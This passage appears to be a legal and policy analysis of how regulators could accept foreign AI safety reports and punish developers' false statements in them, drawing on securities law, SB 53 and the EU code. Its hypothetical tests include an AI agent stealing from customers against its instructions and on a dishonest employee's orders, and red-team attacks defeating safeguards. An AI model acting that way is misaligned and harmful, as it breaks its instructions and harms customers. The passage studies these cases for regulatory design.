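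The potential damages are far larger than any state penalty. Say a developer sells 500 million shares at $80 with a prospectus that misstates the results of a safety test. The truth comes out, and the price is $72 when the buyers sue under section 11. If they all still hold their shares, damages start at:

500,000,000 × ($80 − $72) = $4 billion

That is 4,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation in California. The defendants could reduce the damages in the same way as in the mining example. Buyers in an initial public offering can usually prove more easily than buyers in a later one that their shares came from the offering, at least until insiders start selling older shares. They also have an advantage in suing over the company's forecasts, which the 1995 safe harbor does not protect in an initial offering.

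Section 11 covers the registration statement, so it would not normally apply to a transparency report on the company's website. Rule 10b-5 could apply if investors would reasonably rely on the report, but they would have to prove scienter and show that the false statement was material to an investor. If a developer understated a danger to the public that had little effect on its expected profits, shareholders would have no claim, even though the danger mattered to readers concerned about safety.

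The damages also go to people who bought shares, who may not be the people the model harmed. By contrast, all three state laws provide that a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so a market crash cannot turn an incident into a catastrophe under them. An investor who loses money over a false safety statement has to rely on securities law.

### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Barmann reported in November that a bill to regulate AI remained before Congress even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

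None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state bans on false statements would probably survive. A future Congress could still preempt the bans, either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster suggests that the reciprocity clauses make preemption through conflict less likely, because state officials could reduce a conflict by accepting the federal standard.

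The federal proposals differ in how useful they could be to a state looking for a standard to designate. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. To qualify under the state clauses, any of these proposals would need incident-reporting rules equivalent to the states', and Illinois would also require it to include independent audits.

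A new federal regulator would have some protection against lies even if Congress wrote no special ban. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. A developer that invented a test result in a report to the Commerce Department could be prosecuted under that law. The law does not cover a developer that merely misread its own data, so the state bans would still be needed for careless falsehoods.

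## Whether an AI regulator could accept a foreign safety report and punish falsehoods in it

An AI regulator could accept foreign safety reports on much the same terms as the SEC accepts Canadian prospectuses. Existing law penalizes many of the lies such a report might contain, but they would be harder to prove than lies in a prospectus. Officials can inspect a mine to check whether a shaft has flooded, but they often can't tell whether a model is as safe as its developer claims.

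### One report for several regulators

Developers have reason to want one report that satisfies several governments. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU should help them by making its model reports easy for foreign officials to use. Every report would include a standard summary of each evaluation, covering the model version, the evaluators' access to it, their methods, the statistics and the hazards they tested for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own requirements without ordering another. If each country designs its own template, a developer may have to prepare five packages.

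Christoph wants governments to agree on the minimum contents of these documents "without full mutual recognition", so they would not have to agree on how safe a model must be. This is closer to the "common prospectus" that the SEC considered in 1985 than to the MJDS. Requiring specific contents would also make lies easier to prove. For example, officials could check a developer's count of how many times testers attacked a model, but they could hardly disprove a claim of "extensive testing".

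OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is meant to meet requirements in both California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It is the company's safety framework under California law and the public summary of its separate European framework. It also treats California's transparency report and the EU's model report as two names for the same kind of document.

OpenAI had earlier asked California for much more. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to the governor, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state consider developers compliant once they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California let federal standards replace only its incident-reporting rules. OpenAI's proposal went beyond the MJDS, which requires a Canadian company to file a prospectus and holds it liable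 for false statements in it, because a developer would have needed only to sign the code or make the agreement. Lehane did not say who would punish a signatory that misreported its tests.

### What officials can prove

The main argument against accepting foreign reports is that a regulator cannot prove a safety claim false without a way to check it. A host country that leaves review to another country is especially likely to have this problem, because its own staff may never have examined the model.

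This argument is stronger for some claims in a safety report than for others. In the earlier example, a San Francisco developer hired a laboratory to test its model, and the laboratory got past the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. If the developer reports that the safeguards stopped every attempt, the laboratory's records are enough to prove the statement false, without anyone having to decide how dangerous the model is.

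It is harder to disprove a claim that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers who find no such ability may simply have used the wrong method, which is why OpenAI treats the ability revealed by one round of testing as a minimum. Repeating the test may not show that the developer lied, either. Suppose it reported no successes in 100 attempts, and officials then succeed twice in 100 attempts of their own. If the true success rate is 2 percent and each attempt is independent, the chance of an honest developer seeing no successes is:

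0.98^100 ≈ 13%

If officials succeeded 30 times, luck could not explain the difference. But the developer might say it had tested an earlier version or used weaker methods, and officials would again need the developer's records to check.

A statement that a model's remaining risk is acceptable is mostly opinion, so a regulator would probably have to meet a standard like the one in *Omnicare*. An internal memo calling the safety tests inadequate would be good evidence that the opinion was misleading, but a later accident would not be enough by itself.

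*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside audits. An auditor could rule out material deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Nobody can therefore certify that a safety report is free of lies, but a regulator bringing a case needs to prove only one lie.

Liability should thus work best against false accounts of tests, and a host has reason to prefer reports that describe tests in detail. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored the tests and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs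 from each relevant evaluation, whereas California requires only summaries.

### A draft rule

A host could adapt the MJDS to safety reports in six clauses:

1. The regulator may accept reports written for a foreign authority whose rules require developers to assess severe risks, disclose the results and correct unreliable reports. The developer adds a supplement on any risk that only the host's law covers.
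2. By the day it releases the model in the host country, the developer files the same full report it prepared for the foreign authority and publishes a version of it. The company that trained the model signs the report, even if an affiliate prepared it.
3. The developer appoints a local representative to receive legal papers and keeps one for six years after its last filing.
4. The host's law governs false and misleading statements in the report. Compliance with the foreign rules is evidence of good faith but not a complete defense.
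5. The developer keeps the test records behind the report for five years and gives them to the host on request.
6. The regulator may stop accepting reports from a developer that files a false one, or from all developers if the foreign rules weaken. Developers remain liable for reports they have already filed.

The filing deadline matters because California requires publication by the time of release, while the European code lets a developer acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. The six-year period comes from the SEC's Form F-X.

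| Clause | What California law supplies | What EU law supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying reports | No acceptance of foreign requirements, though a larger document can contain the required information | No formal acceptance, though a foreign report can be evidence of compliance |
| Filing | Publication, but no duty to file the full report | Filing with the AI Office for developers that have signed the code |
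| Representative | None under SB 53 | Required of most developers based outside the EU |
| Liability for falsehood | A ban on false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Fines, most clearly for misleading answers to official requests |
| Records | Five-year retention of redacted text; subpoenas in an investigation | Requests for documents and access to the model |
| Withdrawal | Only for designated federal reporting standards | None for foreign reports |

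California could apply most of the liability clause today. But its Office of Emergency Services could not adopt the whole rule by regulation, because SB 53 lets it designate only federal standards. The legislature would have to authorize the provisions on foreign reports, filing, representatives and withdrawal, and it should put the duty to keep test records in the same law.

The European Commission could begin by explaining which parts of a California report count toward showing compliance with the AI Act. According to its *General FAQ*, developers that do not follow the code must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office. Accepting a California report in place of the documents the Act requires would take new legislation.

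### Testing the rule on three developers

The rule works best when an American developer files its European model report in California, because the state has legal power over the company and most of its records, and the report contains more about testing than California requires. The developer would need to add a few items that the code does not specifically list, such as the languages the model supports and a way for the public to contact the company. These could go on a cover page, much as Form F-10 adds US material to a Canadian prospectus.

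The signature clause prevents a developer from disowning a report signed by an affiliate. OpenAI makes its Irish company responsible for complying with the European code and an American company responsible for complying with SB 53. SB 53's ban on false statements applies to the developer that trained the model. If only the Irish company signed a false report, the American one could argue that it had made no statement.

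Europe would gain much less by accepting a California transparency report. The report may contain only summaries, with redactions, and need not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Some models covered by European law won't have one, because Europe's duties generally start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that have not signed the code would be the most likely to use this option. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Meta as an example in July 2026.

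The Commission could treat the California report as partial evidence and formally request the rest. It should also formally request the report, even if the developer has already sent it, so that the fine for misleading answers clearly applies.

A developer with no assets in the host country could file a false report and ignore the penalty. The state AI laws and the EU's AI Act rely on fines, which are harder to collect abroad than damages.

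A local representative makes it easier to start a case but does not provide the money to pay a fine. The host should therefore require a bond, which is money or a guarantee that it can claim if the developer fails to pay. A $10 million bond would cover ten violations at California's maximum penalty. A bond large enough to cover the highest European fines would keep out many honest developers, so the EU might accept one that covers only part of a fine.

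Barring a developer from the system is a further penalty only if the developer wants to keep doing business in the host country. It does little to a company that has already released its model for anyone to download. Lehane argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey US state laws. However, a company that never files gains nothing from the host's acceptance of foreign reports, and the host can still apply its ordinary rules to local businesses that use the model.

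### A risk that only one law covers

A foreign report can omit a danger because its authors followed a different list of risks. The European code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. California's law does not cover manipulation as such, but it covers murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which the code does not list separately.

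The lists overlap more than their headings suggest. OpenAI puts autonomous crimes under loss of control. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds public security and major accidents to the subjects they must consider. An autonomous crime could therefore belong in a European report even though the code has no heading for it.

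Suppose the San Francisco developer runs three more tests:

- (a) In a trial with 1,000 volunteers, false messages written by the model change how 90 of them plan to vote.
- (b) An AI agent managing a simulated company's accounts steals from customers in 12 of 200 runs, although its instructions forbid this.
- (c) A simulated dishonest employee gives the agent valid passwords and orders it to steal customers' money overnight. It does so in 150 of 200 runs.

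The agent in case (c) obeys its user, so the case is not clearly a loss of control. The agent already has the passwords and deceives no one, so the case may not fit the code's hacking or manipulation categories either. But the agent commits theft without supervision, and California's law covers that if the theft could cause catastrophic losses. The table assumes that the developer's report leaves out the test.

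| Omitted test | European model report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulating voters | Incomplete | Not incomplete |
| (b) Stealing against instructions | Incomplete if relevant to loss of control, as it probably is | Incomplete if the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment |
| (c) Stealing on a user's orders | Incomplete only if relevant to a systemic risk in scope | Incomplete if the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment |

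An incomplete report isn't necessarily misleading. If the European report omits case (a) and makes no claim about manipulation, the developer has broken its commitment to report the results but may not have told a half-truth. The developer would be telling a half-truth if, after a similar test gave a reassuring result, it wrote that "testing found no significant ability to manipulate voters" and left out the 90 volunteers.

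The California report can be complete and still mislead. For example, it might state that the agent "followed its instructions in every financial test" and omit case (b) because the possible losses were well below $1 billion. That statement would be false, but if it concerned neither catastrophic risk nor the developer's own framework, California would have to rely on its general consumer protection law.

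A report is not incomplete or misleading if it omits a subject the law doesn't require and the omission doesn't distort any of the report's claims. A California report can leave out case (a) if it makes clear that it covers only weapons and hacking. A European report might lawfully omit case (c) if the developer reasonably found no systemic risk in it. A developer that states in its report that it did not test for manipulation may have done an inadequate assessment, but it has not deceived readers.

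Using one framework for both laws can change these answers, because California holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. If the framework promises a manipulation test and the developer falsely claims to have completed every required test, California may be able to penalize the claim even though manipulation isn't on California's own list. OpenAI reduces this risk by calling its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and setting no detailed risk levels for it.

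If California accepted European reports, it would need a supplement on autonomous crimes to cover case (c). Its own staff would have to read that supplement, since the AI Office would have little reason to check information that only California required. The SEC had the same problem with the reconciliations to American accounting rules in Canadian filings.

California should also decide whether to penalize developers for a missing manipulation test. Under the SEC's approach, accepting the European rules would make breaking them a violation in California too. A narrower rule would leave the AI Office to deal with missing items that the European rules require. California could still punish false statements and half-truths anywhere in the report, as well as omissions about risks its own law covers. This would respect the legislature's choice not to regulate manipulation, while still prohibiting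 developers from lying about it.

### Confidential reports and redactions

The AI Office receives the full European model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Article 78 of the AI Act protects the report's confidential contents. According to METR, developers have to publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's transparency report, by contrast, is public.

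A difference between the full and public versions of a report can be useful evidence. If a developer lists 30 successful attacks in the full version but states in the public one that there were none, the full version proves that the public statement is false. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* recommends a similar check to find intended behaviors that a developer has left out of its description of how a model should behave. Officials would compare that description with the developer's advertising, safety framework and model report.

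California cannot make this comparison if it has only the public version, so the draft rule requires the full report. Developers' secrets would then need new protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from public records requests, but does not mention full model reports because the state doesn't collect them. Without a clear exemption, developers would have reason to avoid the system or write vaguer reports.

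Redaction does not by itself make a report misleading. If the San Francisco developer blacks out a row in a table and explains that it contains biological details, readers can see that a result is missing. The company may mislead them if it deletes the row without marking the deletion and writes that the model "passed the tests shown". California does not allow developers to redact a result just because it is bad. A host should judge the public and confidential versions separately, because a fact that appears only in the confidential version can't correct a false impression among the public.

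### Readers who are not investors

Under securities law, materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important. SB 53 does not define "materially" or specify the intended reader. The public, business customers and safety officials may use the same report for different decisions.

A host state could ask whether the truth would have mattered to a reasonable member of the audience for that version. A customer might choose another model after learning that 30 of 100 attacks succeeded. An official might open an investigation or ask for stronger safeguards. The state would not have to show that any particular person believed the false claim, because it would be seeking a penalty rather than compensation.

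The reader's expertise can also affect whether a statement misleads. "The safeguards stopped most attempts" could give the public too favorable an impression, but an AI Office evaluator who also receives the full results can see the failures. The court in *Sanofi* reasoned similarly about sophisticated investors. A developer should not be able to excuse a misleading public summary by arguing that an expert would have understood it correctly.

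### Tests that later prove wrong

Better methods often reveal abilities that earlier testers missed. Suppose a laboratory finds 2 successful attacks in 100 attempts in March, and a new technique produces 60 in June. The March report was accurate if it described the method and the result correctly. It would have been misleading if it had said that no technique could defeat the safeguards, because the laboratory had not established that.

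The California State Assembly listed SB 53's good-faith exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a reduction in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The exemption protects a developer that makes an honest claim in March, but it should not apply if the developer repeats that claim in July after reading June results that contradict it.

The EU code goes further by requiring an update when new evidence materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. One reason for an update is a development that makes earlier evaluations unreliable. California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but it doesn't similarly require developers to correct an old report after a better test. It isn't clear whether leaving the March report online counts as making a new statement. A host that accepts European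 reports should therefore require the developer to file every European update too. The code gives developers five business days after confirming an update to provide it to the AI Office, and the host could set the same deadline.

### Free-speech objections in the United States

American developers could argue that a safety report law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled controversial categories of content, such as hate speech. A requirement to explain why a model's risk is acceptable might face a similar challenge, but a requirement to disclose what happened in a test is easier to defend because it covers facts about a commercial product. If filing a foreign report is optional, it is also harder for a developer to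 argue that the acceptance rule forces it to adopt another government's opinions.

Punishing lies raises a separate constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects some false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. The lead opinion distinguished that law from laws against fraud and false statements to government officials. A rule against false factual claims in a signed report to a regulator would therefore be constitutionally safer than a general ban on false statements about AI risk.

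SB 53's existing ban is broader and could apply to a chief executive's public essay about the likelihood of catastrophe, although the good-faith exemption would usually protect such an essay. If the acceptance rule covered only filed reports and their published versions, the state would not have to judge most public debate about AI.

### Finding the evidence

An outside auditor could catch some falsehoods without solving the hardest problems in model testing. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). METR describes these as procedural audits, which check whether developers followed the required processes rather than whether their models are safe. But an auditor who compares the laboratory's table with a claim that every safeguard worked should still notice that the claim is false.

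The Illinois Attorney General receives only a redacted audit report. The developer keeps the full copy, so an investigator still needs a way to obtain it. Another weakness is that changes to a system can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend periodic reviews and new ones after major changes.

Lawmakers disagree about making outside checks compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators removed requirements for third-party evaluation from both the California and New York bills before they became law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) argues that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet and that government examiners should do the work first. A small host may lack the staff to do this. It could instead require an independent audit with each foreign report, but qualified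 auditors are so scarce that this might do more to delay honest developers than to expose dishonest ones.

Employees may provide better evidence of deliberate lies because they can know which results a manager decided to leave out. But SB 53's protection for safety employees does not list foreign regulators among those they may alert. The AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, but METR notes that the EU's enforceable protection covers employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco who alerts the AI Office to a false report may therefore have less protection than one who alerts California authorities.

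Illinois may protect more people. METR explains that the state's amended whistleblower law bars retaliation against those who disclose a violation in good faith, and does not specify who may receive the disclosure. A host that accepts a foreign report should state explicitly that employees may alert either regulator. It should also protect staff at outside laboratories, who might hold the original test results but are not the developer's employees.

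Regulators will still need each other's records, as the SEC and Canadian commissions do. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements, though how this would apply to a US state is uncertain. SB 53 lets California send incident and employee reports to state bodies and the federal government but does not mention foreign regulators. A sharing agreement would need to cover test records as well as incidents, and California would probably need legislation to carry it out.

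Evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide evidence that a developer knew of a danger it later denied. According to CSIS, the center has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But these agreements are voluntary, and SB 53 cannot require a federal agency to give its results to California.
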